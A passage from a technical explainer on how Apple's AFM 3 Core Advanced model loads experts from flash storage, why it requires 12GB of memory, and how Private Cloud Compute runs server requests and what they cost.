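4. Together, these parts form a dense model with 1 to 4 billion parameters, which generates the text or speech.
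5. During a longer answer, the dense block periodically picks again, and the device swaps experts where the new choice differs from the old one. On Simon's Mac, this happened about every 32 tokens, or roughly every 25 English words.

Picking experts again partway through an answer helps when the subject changes. If someone asks an app for a short history of Lisbon followed by a packing list in Portuguese, the experts that suit the history may not suit the packing list.

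The shared experts reduce copying. If a request uses 1 billion parameters and 700 million of them are shared, the device has to fetch at most 300 million from flash storage. Apple says that a high percentage of the experts are shared but doesn't give the figure.

Apple sets the number of active parameters in advance for each kind of task. It says the device can load weights "incrementally" for requests of varying difficulty, which suggests that the device adds experts to those already in memory rather than reloading them all.

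Simon also found a "draft" model of about 9MB beside the main one. The name suggests a common way of speeding up a language model, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in a single pass. When the predictions are right, the main model goes through its parameters once for several tokens instead of once for each.

### How ordinary mixture-of-experts models work

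In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, each layer has a router that picks a few experts for every token. *Paging the Experts* (Shams, 2026) describes a typical case, the public model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers with 256 routed experts each. It uses eight per layer, so every token goes through 320 experts, and the next token may need many experts that this one didn't use.

On a server that holds the whole model in memory, switching experts takes little time, so the model can adapt to each word. A device that keeps the experts in flash storage has to wait whenever it needs one that isn't in memory. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026), a paper on running a model of about 750 billion parameters on a MacBook Air with 24GB of memory, explains why this wait is hard to hide. The router must run first to determine which experts are needed, and the system must then read any missing ones before it can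 use them. This sequence repeats in layer after layer.

Choosing experts for every token is also a poor fit for Apple's Neural Engine, which works best when each calculation has a fixed size and order. With a router in every layer, the size and order depend on the text. In *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs*, Benazir and Lin (2026) list operations that such models need and the Neural Engine does not support, including picking the highest-scoring experts and sending tokens to them. Their system leaves those steps to the main processor, and they found that coordinating it with the Neural Engine can take more than 60 percent of the running time in the worst case.

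Once the experts for AFM 3 Core Advanced are chosen, it runs as a dense model of fixed size until the next choice. Simon's power readings showed it running on the Neural Engine while the graphics processor was idle. Leaving the graphics processor free is a clear advantage on a phone, where it also has to draw the screen, though Apple has not given this as a reason for the design.

### Why loading experts for every token is too slow

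When a model reads parameters from storage for every token, its maximum speed in tokens per second is the read speed divided by the amount of data read per token (*Cacheable by Design?*, 2026).

BGR's *Apple's 256GB iPhone 17 Models Appear To Have A Surprise Shortcoming* reports that a 256GB iPhone Air, one of the phones that run the larger model, read data at about 3,247MB per second in a YouTuber's benchmark.

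In this example, a request uses the model's largest setting, 4 billion active parameters, which take up 1GB at two bits each. The answer is 100 tokens long, and the phone reads the full 1GB from flash storage each time it chooses experts.

| When the phone chooses experts | Data read from flash storage | Time spent reading |
|---|---|---|
| For every token | 100GB | 31 seconds |
| At the start and after every 32 tokens | 4GB | 1.2 seconds |
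| Once, at the start | 1GB | 0.3 seconds |

A 100-token answer is only about 75 words, so spending half a minute loading experts into memory to produce it would make the model too slow for conversation. Choosing new experts only every 32 tokens keeps the delay small, and the actual delay should be even smaller because the shared experts are already in memory.

Three papers on running language models on phones give quite different speeds for flash storage. *MNN-LLM* (2025) gives 0.45 to 3GB per second for a common type, *Lever* (2026) gives 5GB as typical, and *NORmal* (2026) gives 4.2 to 10GB for recent types. The conclusion is the same across this range, because even at 10GB per second, reading 100GB takes 10 seconds. BGR also reports that 256GB versions of the iPhone 17 Pro have slower storage than versions with more capacity, so loading may take longer on those phones than on the iPhone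 Air.

Memory is much faster. *MNN-LLM* gives about 58GB per second for one common type, so reading 1GB takes less than 0.02 seconds. This speed matters because, even after loading the active parameters, the phone has to read all of them for every token.

The illustration may make ordinary mixture-of-experts models look too slow, because they can also keep some parts in memory, including recently used experts. At the 1-billion setting, the data read per token also drops to 250MB, which would allow about 13 tokens per second, faster than most people read. But benchmarks like the one BGR reports measure long, continuous reads, which are the easiest kind for flash storage. A model that fetches scattered experts and waits for each batch will be slower.

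### Instruction-Following Pruning

Apple's design builds on Instruction-Following Pruning, a method that a team mostly from Apple published a year before the model. Pruning removes parameters from a trained model to make it smaller and faster. The removal is normally permanent, so a model pruned for coding may lose parameters it needs for history. *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead selects a different set of parameters to use for each prompt and leaves the full model intact.

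Their method prunes the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a language model's parameters. A feed-forward block processes each token in two steps. The first step, FF₁, turns the input X into a long list of numbers, one for each "unit" in the block. The second step, FF₂, combines those numbers into the output. Without pruning, the block therefore calculates FF₂(FF₁(X)). With pruning, it calculates:

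FF₂(FF₁(X) ⊙ m)

Here m is the mask, a list with a 1 for each unit to keep and a 0 for each unit to drop, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A unit with a 0 adds nothing to the output, so the device does not need its parameters for either step. The number of 1s is fixed in advance, so the pruned model is always the same size.

The table below shows a toy example of a block with six units and a mask that keeps three of them. For simplicity, the output is a single number.

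| Unit | Result of FF₁ | Weight in FF₂ | Contribution without the mask | Mask | Contribution with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Output** | | | **9.5** | | **9** |

The mask removes half the units but changes the output only from 9.5 to 9. A mask of the same size that kept units 2, 3 and 6 would give only 0.5, though those three might be the ones that matter for another prompt. In the real 9-billion-parameter model, each layer has 24,576 units, and the mask keeps 6,656 of them, about 27 percent.

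A predictor, a second language model with only 302 million parameters, chooses the mask. It reads the prompt and scores every unit in every layer, which takes about 1.4 million scores for the 9-billion-parameter model. The mask keeps the highest-scoring units in each layer.

Hou and colleagues trained the predictor and the main model together. The predictor outputs a mask that selects units, the main model predicts the next token using only those units, and training adjusts both models to reduce the error. The predictor learns which units help with which prompts, while the main model learns to organize its abilities so that a small selection of units is enough.

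A mask of only 0s and 1s would make the predictor hard to train. Training works by small adjustments, and slightly raising the score for unit 2 would usually leave such a mask unchanged, so there would be no way to tell whether the adjustment helped. A method called SoftTopK solves this by first giving each unit a value between 0 and 1, with the values adding up to the number of units to keep. In the toy example, these could be 0.95, 0.1, 0.05, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.15, which add up to 3. The method then sets all but the three highest to 0. The remaining values can still change slightly, and training can use the effect of each change to adjust the predictor.

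The training had two stages. In the first, the team cut ordinary text into chunks of equal length, and the predictor used each chunk to choose the units for the next one. In the second, it learned from several million examples of prompts and answers. In a separate test with the 6-billion-parameter model, adding the first stage raised the score on MATH, a set of math problems, from 13.5 to 20.1.

### How well the method worked

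Hou and colleagues cut models with 6, 9 and 12 billion parameters down to 3 billion active parameters each. They compared these models with an ordinary dense model of 3 billion parameters and with a dense model of 9 billion, which served as a rough upper limit. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Dense 3B | 6B cut to 3B | 9B cut to 3B | 12B cut to 3B | Dense 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (average of three tests) | 34.3 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 43.0 | 44.2 |
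| Math problems (MATH) | 31.8 | 36.2 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 37.3 |
| Multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 61.8 | 63.1 | 65.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 27.3 | 29.0 | 31.3 | 32.5 | 38.6 |
| Common-sense reasoning (WinoGrande) | 69.8 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 68.4 | 74.3 |

The method worked best for coding and math. On the coding tests, the 9-billion-parameter model pruned to 3 billion closed more than three quarters of the gap between the two dense models. On open-ended requests, which are closer to what most people ask of an assistant, it closed only about a third of the gap. On WinoGrande, all three pruned models did worse than the dense 3-billion model.

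The dense 3-billion model had trained on 9 trillion tokens and the others on 5 trillion, so more training data does not explain the gains. Starting with a larger model does not fully explain them either. The team also tested a 3-billion model that it had permanently pruned from a larger one and then trained further with a 12-billion model as its teacher. That model averaged 37.7 on coding, compared with 42.0 for the 9-billion model with a new mask for each prompt.

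The team also tried a single mask for a whole task. It gave the predictor a general instruction, such as to act as an expert Python programmer, and used the resulting mask for every problem in the set. The scores barely changed in most cases. A phone might therefore be able to keep one set of experts for a feature such as dictation, which does much the same job every time, and rarely load others, although Apple has not said that it does this.

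In the first layer, the masks selected almost the same units for very different prompts, while in later layers the selection depended on the subject. Math and physics questions shared many units, for instance, but history questions used others. If Apple's model works similarly, this would help explain why keeping a large shared part in memory makes sense.

Hou and colleagues measured the response times below, in seconds, on graphics processors, with a prompt of 4,000 tokens and four answers of 100 tokens each. The last row shows an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 14.3 billion parameters, 2.7 billion of them active.

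| Model | Choosing and loading parameters | Reading the prompt | Writing the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 9B | None | 0.85 | 7.16 |
| 9B cut to 3B | 0.11 | 0.36 | 5.58 |
| Dense 3B | None | 0.36 | 5.68 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | None | 0.62 | 28.43 |

The pruned model was about as fast as the dense 3-billion-parameter model. Choosing and loading its parameters took about 2 percent of the total time. Compared with the full 9-billion-parameter model, the first token appeared 44 percent sooner, and generating the text took 22 percent less time. For Llama 3.1, a public 8-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 43 and 35 percent.

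The paper's summary gives larger reductions, of up to 57 percent in the time to the first token and 41 percent in writing time. The 57 percent figure roughly matches the published timings if you exclude the 0.11 seconds for choosing and loading. None of the published timings gives a 41 percent reduction.

The mixture-of-experts model took five times as long to write its answers as the pruned one. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the many expert weights it has to read. The two are different models from different developers, so some of the gap may have other causes.

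### What Apple changed

The paper shows that choosing parameters for each prompt can work, but its experiments did not include the model Apple released, which differs in several ways.

| | Hou and colleagues | AFM 3 Core Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 6, 9 or 12 billion | 20 billion |
| Active parameters | 3 billion | 1 to 4 billion |
| What the model selects | Single units | Experts, in addition to shared ones |
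| Timing of the choice | Once per prompt or task | At the start, then periodically |
| Tested or advertised uses | Text | Text, images and speech |
| Hardware | Graphics processors | Apple's chips, with the model in flash storage |

The most important difference is how much of the model is active. The paper tested models with as little as a quarter of their parameters active, while Apple's voices and dictation use a twentieth. Scores improved as the full model grew from 6 to 12 billion parameters, which is a good sign for a 20-billion model, but 3 billion parameters were active in all those tests. The tests did not measure how well a model works with 1 billion active, or how well it handles speech.

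Choosing experts instead of single units probably makes loading faster. A unit in the paper's models has about 4,000 parameters, which would take roughly 1KB at two bits each. Loading selected units would mean reading thousands of these small pieces from across the flash storage, which takes longer than a few large reads. Simon found that Apple's model fills its expert cache in blocks of 294,912 bytes, almost 300 times as large. The selection is less precise, however, because loading an expert means loading all its units, including any that aren't useful.

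Apple's model periodically chooses new units while it writes. This is similar to the first stage of the paper's training, in which the predictor chose new units for each chunk of text based on the chunk before it.

Apple has not published the size of the block that picks the experts. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as a separate transformer, the standard type of language model. That would match the paper's predictor, but Apple describes the block only as a "lightweight, dense block".

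The article also partly explains Google's role in the models, which Apple's June overview left unclear. It quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, calling them "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". Distillation trains one model to imitate the output of another, usually larger one. Simon also found that the model divides text into tokens with the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models.

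Simon's measurements are the best evidence that the design works in practice. Two seconds after a long request, Apple's model and the two small models that screen requests for safety took up about 2.1GB of memory, while an open model of the same class took up about 16GB. On a set of 20 math problems, Apple's model used about a third of the energy of the best open one, but it came last of the four models tested. Twenty problems are too few for a firm ranking, though the result is consistent with Apple's advice to developers not to use the on-device model for basic math, code or logical reasoning. The method did best on math and coding in the paper, so its gains there do not carry over in full to the released model.

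### Running other large models from flash storage

Apple's researchers were working on this problem well before AFM 3. Their 2023 paper *LLM in a flash* looked at models too big for a device's memory and proposed reading less data in larger pieces. In March 2026, a developer named Dan Woods used its ideas to run a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters on a MacBook Pro with 48GB of memory, at more than 5.5 tokens per second (Willison, 2026). Six days later, Willison noted that someone had the same model running on an iPhone, but at only 0.6 tokens per second, so a 75-word answer would take nearly three minutes.

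Shams, an independent researcher, published much more thorough iPhone measurements in September. Shams wrote an app called Routide that runs Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The model has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Its experts take up 18GB at about four bits per parameter, so they cannot all fit in the phone's memory. Routide stores them in flash and keeps a limited number of recently used ones in a reserved part of memory, called a cache. If none of the experts for a token are in the cache, the app has to read 566MB from flash.

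In short tests, Routide generated 2.2 to 3.2 tokens per second, depending on the size of the cache. In four longer runs of 512 tokens, it generated 1.8 to 2.1 tokens per second and took about five minutes per run. Each of these runs read about 320GB of expert data, nearly 18 times the combined size of all the experts. The formula from *Cacheable by Design?* gives a theoretical limit of 5.7 tokens per second at the iPhone Air's read speed, and the longer runs reached about a third of that.

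A bigger cache helps, but the gains are uneven. A 512 MiB (537MB) cache holds 303 experts, but each token needs 320. Routide normally discards the expert that has gone unused the longest, so by the time it has worked through all 40 layers and returns to the first, it has always discarded the experts it needs there. In a replay of five recorded runs, no request found its expert in the cache. A 576 MiB cache holds 341 experts, and 39 percent of requests found theirs in it. With the smaller cache, discarding experts at random instead raised the share from zero to 19 percent.

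Another possible remedy is to read experts before they are needed. *DeepInfer-Mac* gained 21 percent in speed by predicting which experts the next layer would need, but read 5.4 percent more data. Shams tried a different prediction rule and found no reliable benefit. The rule saved 41 seconds in one pair of long runs but less than three seconds in the other.

The approach is also demanding for the phone. Shams stopped one series of tests after the phone warmed up, and a single 512-token request used an estimated 1.9 percent of the battery in less than four and a half minutes, including power for the screen. Memory use peaked at a modest 2.0 to 2.9GB. The tests show that a phone can run such a model, but Shams did not assess the quality of the answers or compare the model with a smaller one that fits in memory, so it remains unclear whether the approach is worthwhile.

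Routide and AFM 3 Core Advanced both keep experts in flash storage, but Routide runs a model that picks new experts for every token, so it may have to read up to 18GB over 32 tokens. Apple's model picks experts once over the same 32 tokens and has to read at most about 1GB, even at its largest setting. Routide's advantage is that it works with a model anyone can download, while Apple had to train its own model to use the same experts across multiple tokens.

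A possible compromise is to let a model choose experts for every token but train it to favor those already in memory. *Cacheable by Design?* tried to train routers for this kind of reuse and reported a negative result. One failed attempt doesn't rule the idea out, but it makes Apple's more drastic change easier to understand.

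## Why the threshold is 12GB

Apple has not published the calculation behind the 12GB requirement, but it can be roughly reconstructed from the size of the model, Apple's earlier technical report and measurements of the released software. AFM 3 Core Advanced would probably fit in the memory of an 8GB iPhone, but it would leave much less for the operating system and open apps than on a 12GB iPhone. The case for 12GB therefore depends mostly on how much memory the system and apps need.

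### How much memory the parameters need

A simple rule gives the memory that a model's parameters take up:

Gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits into bytes. For 20 billion parameters at four bits, the result is 20 × 4 ÷ 8 = 10GB.

| Parameters | At 2 bits each | At 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (lowest setting of AFM 3 Core Advanced) | 0.25GB | 0.5GB |
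| 3 billion (all of AFM 3 Core) | 0.75GB | 1.5GB |
| 4 billion (highest setting of AFM 3 Core Advanced) | 1GB | 2GB |
| 20 billion (all of AFM 3 Core Advanced) | 5GB | 10GB |

Both columns are assumptions, because Apple has not published how many bits per parameter its 2026 models use. Four bits is a common choice on phones. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at that precision by 2026.

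Apple more likely uses two bits per parameter, as it did for its 2025 on-device model, which also had about 3 billion parameters (Apple, 2025). Each parameter in that model could take one of four values, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, multiplied by a scale. With a scale of 0.3, for example, 0.417 becomes 0.45. Apple then added adapters, small sets of extra parameters that recover some of the lost quality.

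*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* disputes that Apple used two bits throughout. The paper is right about the table that turns tokens into numbers, which Apple stored at four bits. For the rest of the model, Apple's own report of two bits is the better source, and that figure also fits the size of the model file that Simon found.

The active parameters alone cannot explain the 12GB requirement. At two bits each, the 1 billion that handle dictation and voices need 0.25GB. AFM 3 Core would need 0.75GB at the same precision, and 8GB phones already run it.

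### The rest of the memory budget

A language model also stores a set of numbers in memory for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. This store is called the key-value cache. Apple's 2025 model used eight bits for each number. The last 37.5 percent of its layers reused the caches of earlier layers, which made the total cache 37.5 percent smaller.

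Apple has not published the dimensions of AFM 3 Core Advanced. If it has 32 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each, every token adds about 66KB at eight bits. A record of 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, would take up 262MB, or 164MB if the layers share records as they did in 2025. Most dictated messages are far shorter, but speech uses tokens quickly. The research version of the speech system that Hwang and colleagues describe handles about 25 audio tokens per second, so 4,000 tokens would cover less than three minutes of speech.

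The detokenizer adds 21MB, or 350MB if all its files are in memory. A component for understanding images may also need memory, though dictation has no obvious use for it. In the 2025 model, that component had 300 million parameters, which would take up 600MB at 16 bits each.

A bigger unknown is whether an iPhone 17 Pro keeps the smaller model, AFM 3 Core, loaded for other features. That would take another 0.75 to 1.5GB. The phone might instead load one model at a time.

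| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 0.25GB (1 billion at 2 bits) | 2GB (4 billion at 4 bits) |
| Record of 4,000 tokens | 0.16GB | 0.26GB |
| Detokenizer | 0.02GB | 0.35GB |
| Image component | None | 0.6GB |
| AFM 3 Core | None | 1.5GB |
| **Total** | **0.4GB** | **4.7GB** |
| Left on an 8GB phone | 7.6GB | 3.3GB |
| Left on a 12GB phone | 11.6GB | 7.3GB |

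The low estimate is almost certainly too low. On Simon's Mac, 667MB of the model stayed in memory all the time. Part of that may be the table that turns tokens into numbers. Simon found 262,144 tokens, and if the table holds 2,048 numbers for each, at four bits per number, it would take up 268MB.

Simon's total of about 2.1GB, which includes two small safety models, is the best single figure available. A phone may use less, since a Mac with 48GB has little need to free memory quickly. If an 8GB phone needed 2.1GB, it would have 5.9GB left.

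In Shams's iPhone tests, the cache for experts took up at most 0.6GB of the app's peak memory use of 2.0 to 2.9GB. The rest held parameters that the model always needs, the record of the conversation and working space. This 35-billion-parameter model would have left around 5GB free on an 8GB phone, but Shams ran it only on a 12GB phone and did not establish a minimum.

### Room for the system and other apps

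The largest unknown in the memory budget is how much iOS and apps use. Apple does not appear to publish a figure for iOS, and the needs of apps vary widely.

When memory runs short, iOS closes background apps. Someone who goes back to one has to wait while it reloads, and may lose their place. Dictation strains memory because people dictate into another app, so the phone has to hold both the app and the model. Someone might dictate a reply in Messages while a map gives directions and a podcast plays. On an 8GB phone, a 2.1GB model would make iOS close apps sooner. A 12GB phone would still have 9.9GB left, more than the iPhone 17 has in total.

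Extra memory could also make Siri respond faster, because the phone could keep the model loaded between requests. The gain is probably small for dictation, because loading 667MB from flash storage takes about 0.2 seconds at the iPhone Air's read speed. The delay could be longer if the phone first had to close other apps to make room.

The model may need less than 12GB. Apple's recent iPhones have either 8GB or 12GB of memory, so a model that ran well with 9GB would still require a 12GB phone. TechRepublic pointed out that Apple has not explained whether 12GB is a technical minimum or a cautious choice.

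### Checking the estimate against storage

The storage Apple Intelligence takes up is a check on the size of the full model. In *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models*, Christoffel (2026) reported the increase in required storage from 8GB to 14GB in September.

Simon's model file, the small draft model and the detokenizer's files add up to 5.3GB, which accounts for most of the 6GB increase. At four bits, the model alone would take 10GB, leaving only 4GB for everything else, which can need up to 8GB on other devices. The storage requirement therefore supports the two-bit estimate.

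The check is only approximate, because the storage requirement covers much more than one model. MacRumors' *macOS 15.4 Beta 'Hides' Amount of Storage Used by Apple Intelligence* (2025) reports a total of up to 7GB, including machine learning models "and related assets". In iOS 27, these probably include AFM 3 Core, the safety models, adapters and voice files. Apple also warns that storage use can temporarily exceed the requirement around a software update, while the device downloads new models and removes old ones.

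Apple Intelligence can also take up much less flash storage than the maximum. In *Proposing Expressive Siri Offload via Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for 8GB Devices*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user reported that it took up 6.21GB of storage on an iPhone with 8GB of memory, and argued that this left "no technical justification" for withholding the voices. An iPhone 17 would have enough storage for the full 20-billion-parameter model, but the dispute is about whether it has enough memory to run the model alongside everything else.

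### Engineering need or product strategy

Apple may have set the requirement because it found the model too slow on 8GB devices, or too disruptive to other apps. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* says that running such a model on a 12GB phone "is no joke". Saleem's alternative explanation is that Apple wanted to sell more expensive devices. The gadget magazine Stuff was surprised by the restriction because neither feature sounded especially demanding.

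The model's design gives some support to skeptics of the 12GB requirement. Apple keeps the full model in flash storage to save memory, so it is odd that the memory requirement rose, although other uses of memory could still justify the increase.

The iPad is the best test of whether memory sets the threshold, because Apple has sold the M4 chip with different amounts of it. According to iDrop News' *The Best iOS 27 AI Features Will Require an iPhone 17 Pro*, the 2024 iPad Pro had 8GB of memory with 256GB or 512GB of storage, and 16GB with more storage. The 2026 M4 iPad Air has 12GB in every version. The cheaper iPad Air therefore runs the larger model, while the more expensive iPad Pros with 8GB do not.

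A real memory limit would produce this result, which is hard to explain as an attempt to favor Apple's most expensive products. Apple could still have a sales motive, since owners of a two-year-old iPad Pro now have a reason to replace it.

iPhones offer no such comparison. The A19 chip in the iPhone 17 comes with 8GB, and the A19 Pro in the more expensive models comes with 12GB, so the chip and the memory always change together. iDrop News also reports that the M3 iPad Air has only 8GB. That explains why Apple's conditions start at the M4 for iPads but the M3 for Macs: an M3 iPad would fail the memory requirement anyway.

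Apple's exclusion of M1 and M2 Macs with enough memory is harder to justify on engineering grounds. The model runs on the Neural Engine, and the versions in these chips may be too slow, but Apple has not published the model's speed on any chip. Apple may also have wanted to avoid adapting and testing the model for older hardware. The exclusion of these Macs is not evidence that the memory requirement is artificial, because M3 Macs with 8GB are excluded too.

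The short list of features that require 12GB is evidence both for and against a sales motive. MacRumors found it "shorter than the hardware requirements might suggest". If Apple's main aim had been to sell the iPhone 17 Pro, it could have withheld something more attractive, such as personal context. But the features it did withhold, dictation and voices, use the model's lowest setting, so they are the least likely to need extra memory.

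Apple could have offered only the 1-billion-parameter setting on 8GB phones, but it would then have had to test and support another configuration, and developers would have had to handle it in their apps. Apple may reasonably have decided that two features were not worth the extra work. If so, it set the 12GB requirement for convenience rather than because of a hardware limit.

### Memory prices and the choice of 8GB

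Even if AFM 3 Core Advanced needs 12GB of memory, Apple made a business decision about which iPhones would have that much. It was publishing research on running large models from flash storage in 2023, but still released the iPhone 17 with 8GB in September 2025. The smaller amount kept costs down and left the Pro models with an advantage.

Memory became more expensive after that. According to a Korean report that MacRumors cited for its 12GB forecast, Apple would keep the standard iPhone 18 at $799 and absorb the higher memory costs to gain market share. The report gives no memory prices, so it does not show how much the extra 4GB would cost Apple.

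Higher memory prices in 2026 cannot explain why the iPhone 17 has 8GB, since Apple had already released it. They also don't change how much memory the model needs. They could affect how soon cheaper iPhones qualify, because adding 4GB to every standard iPhone is a large expense at Apple's scale. Kuo's forecast of 9GB for the iPhone 18 would be consistent with Apple trying to limit that expense.

The iPhone 18 will provide some evidence about Apple's motives. If the standard iPhone 18 gets 12GB at the same price, Apple will have dropped the distinction between its standard and Pro phones after one generation, which would be strange if the threshold were meant to create that distinction. If the phone gets 9GB and Apple still withholds the AI model, both explanations will remain possible.

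On current evidence, Apple most likely chose 8GB for the iPhone 17 for commercial reasons, then set a cautious memory requirement for the new AI model. The iPad lineup makes a purely commercial requirement unlikely, and the memory budget makes it equally unlikely that an 8GB phone is incapable of running the model.

### The measurement that would settle it

Apple's executives do not appear to have explained the 12GB figure. Federighi's reference to the "most capable" systems and Apple's statement that its most capable chips "unlocked" the model are compatible with either explanation. Apple also has not disclosed the model's peak memory use on an iPhone, the share of experts that always stay in memory, or whether AFM 3 Core stays loaded alongside the model.

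A test of both features on an 8GB iPhone would be the most useful evidence. Apple could publish the response times, the peak memory use and the number of background apps iOS had to close. Outsiders cannot run this test because Apple blocks the features on those phones. The user in the developer forum thread found the voices still unavailable on an iPhone 16 Pro in the first beta of iOS 27.3.

A developer could approximate the test on an iPhone 17 Pro with an app that fills 4GB of memory with random data, which iOS cannot usefully compress. If iOS allowed one app to hold that much, the phone would have about 8GB left and the same chip. The developer could then dictate a long message with a normal set of apps open. If dictation stalled or iOS closed several of those apps, that would be strong evidence of an engineering need for 12GB. If nothing noticeable changed, Apple would struggle to justify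 the requirement on memory grounds.

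## What runs on servers and what it costs Apple

Server features don't depend on how much memory a phone has, so they work as well on an iPhone 17 as on an iPhone 17 Pro. Each request uses data center processor time, which Apple either provides itself or gets from Google. Apple has not published what a Siri request costs.

### Features that use server models

In September, Apple's support page on usage limits listed the main features that rely on server models, including three photo tools: Clean Up, which removes objects; Extend, which adds to the edges of a picture; and Spatial Reframing, which changes its framing. Apple's June overview of the models helps identify which ones the features use.

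| Feature | Server model | How clear Apple is |
|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | Probably AFM 3 Cloud for most requests and AFM 3 Cloud Pro for the hardest | Describes what each model is for, but not which Siri requests go to it |
| Image Playground and Genmoji (custom emoji) | ADM 3 Cloud | Names the model |
| Spatial Reframing | ADM 3 Cloud | Names the model |
| Clean Up and Extend | Probably ADM 3 Cloud | Credits the model with "advanced photo-editing tools" in general |
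| Shortcuts, Apple's app for automating tasks | AFM 3 Cloud or AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Names both models |
| Other companies' apps | Apple's models on Private Cloud Compute | Does not name the models |

AFM 3 Cloud Pro is the only server model that doesn't run on Apple's own chips. It runs in Google Cloud on Blackwell chips, a recent generation of NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs).

In Apple's tests, graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the 2025 server model it replaced on 64.7 percent of text prompts, and preferred the older model on 8.7 percent. AFM 3 Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction by about another 10 percent for text and 14 percent for understanding images. That gain is modest for everyday questions, so Apple has good reason to save the Pro model for difficult ones, especially if it pays Google by usage.

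### When a request leaves the device

According to Apple Must's *WWDC*, the basic rule Apple set out in 2024 is that Apple Intelligence first checks whether it can process a request on the device. If the request needs more computing power, the device sends a server only the data relevant to the task. Apple described the division in similar terms in June 2026. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the servers are for work "more complex than on-device models can handle".

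Apple has not published how the device determines complexity. The device probably summarizes a short note itself and sends a 50-page contract to a server, but Apple doesn't say at what length it switches. A user who picks AFM 3 Cloud for a step in Shortcuts, or a developer who builds an app around Private Cloud Compute, has clearly chosen a server model.

Apple saves money when a request runs on the device, because the user has bought the chip and pays for the electricity. If Apple had run the new dictation on servers for 8GB phones, as Saleem suggested, it would have paid for every message those users dictated.

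### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to give data on a server much the same protection as data on an iPhone. A request goes through these steps:

1. The device checks the server before it sends anything. In this check, called attestation, the servers prove cryptographically which machines they are and how they are configured, as Apple explained in 2024.
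2. If the proof is valid, the device encrypts the relevant data and sends it.
3. The model works out the answer, and the server sends it back in encrypted form.
4. The server keeps none of the user's data.

Apple calls the last step "stateless computation" and makes it one of five requirements. The other four are that technology rather than company policy enforces the promises, that no one, including Apple's staff, has special access to a running server, that an attacker can't target one person's requests, and that outside researchers can verify all this.

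Stateless computation probably makes conversations more expensive. A service that keeps a conversation's key-value cache between messages only has to process the new message. If a Private Cloud Compute server deletes that cache after each answer, the device has to resend the earlier conversation with every follow-up, and the server has to reprocess all of it. Apple has not said whether it has a way to avoid this.

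### The extension to Google's data centers

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only in Apple's data centers and on Apple's chips. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s new Foundation Models explained* (2026) described this arrangement as essential to the original privacy guarantees. The machines in Google Cloud use NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip, so Apple had to find a way to offer the same guarantees on hardware it does not make or house.

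Part of the solution is NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, which isolates data while a chip is processing it. NVIDIA says that this prevents anyone, including the people who built the system, from seeing users' conversations. Apple decided not to rely on it alone. One concern was side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from indirect signs such as timing or power use. Apple therefore added several protections:

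- A permanent record lists every Google Cloud machine in the system, which makes it harder for someone to slip in a tampered one.
- For components that could leak user data, the proof of which software is running depends on security hardware from at least two independent companies.
- A separate, isolated part of the system holds the encryption keys.
- The software that runs the models restarts after a short time, so that an attacker who got in could not stay for long.

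Apple also controls the software, because its devices trust only versions Apple has approved. But Apple said in June that it would add the protections gradually over the summer, so the early test versions did not have all of them.

Because of these measures, Apple pays for more than the chip time needed to generate an answer. Isolation and restarts use some of the servers' capacity, and engineers have to maintain and document two versions of the system. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's, and that the financial terms, the amount of capacity and the Google Cloud regions involved were undisclosed.

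### Why the cost grows with use

An extra calculation in an ordinary calculator app costs the company that built it nothing, because the user's phone does the work. A server model uses processor time and electricity each time it processes a prompt and writes an answer. Apple also needs enough servers for the busiest hours, and some may be idle at night.

Questions cost Apple more to answer in one long conversation than separately. Suppose each question and its answer add 300 tokens. If the model has to reread the whole conversation so far at each turn, it processes 300 tokens at the first turn, 600 at the second and 6,000 at the 20th, or 63,000 in total. Twenty separate questions would take 6,000.

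Images are expensive for a different reason. ADM 3 Cloud is a diffusion model (the "D" stands for diffusion, as 9to5Mac explained), and such models typically turn random noise into a picture over a series of passes, each of which processes the whole image. Someone who asks for four versions of a picture and then edits one starts five of these jobs.

In a multi-step task, one request can set off many calls to the model. To plan a dinner with friends, an assistant might read several messages, check a calendar, search for restaurants and draft an invitation. After each step, the model has to run again to process the result and generate the next action.

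### An illustration of monthly costs

Google's prices for developers give a rough idea of what two kinds of user might cost. Gemini models are a reasonable comparison because Apple built its own models with Gemini technology, but the two companies' models may differ in size and efficiency. The example uses Google's list prices from 2025:

- **Gemini 2.5 Flash**, in place of AFM 3 Cloud: $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million tokens written.
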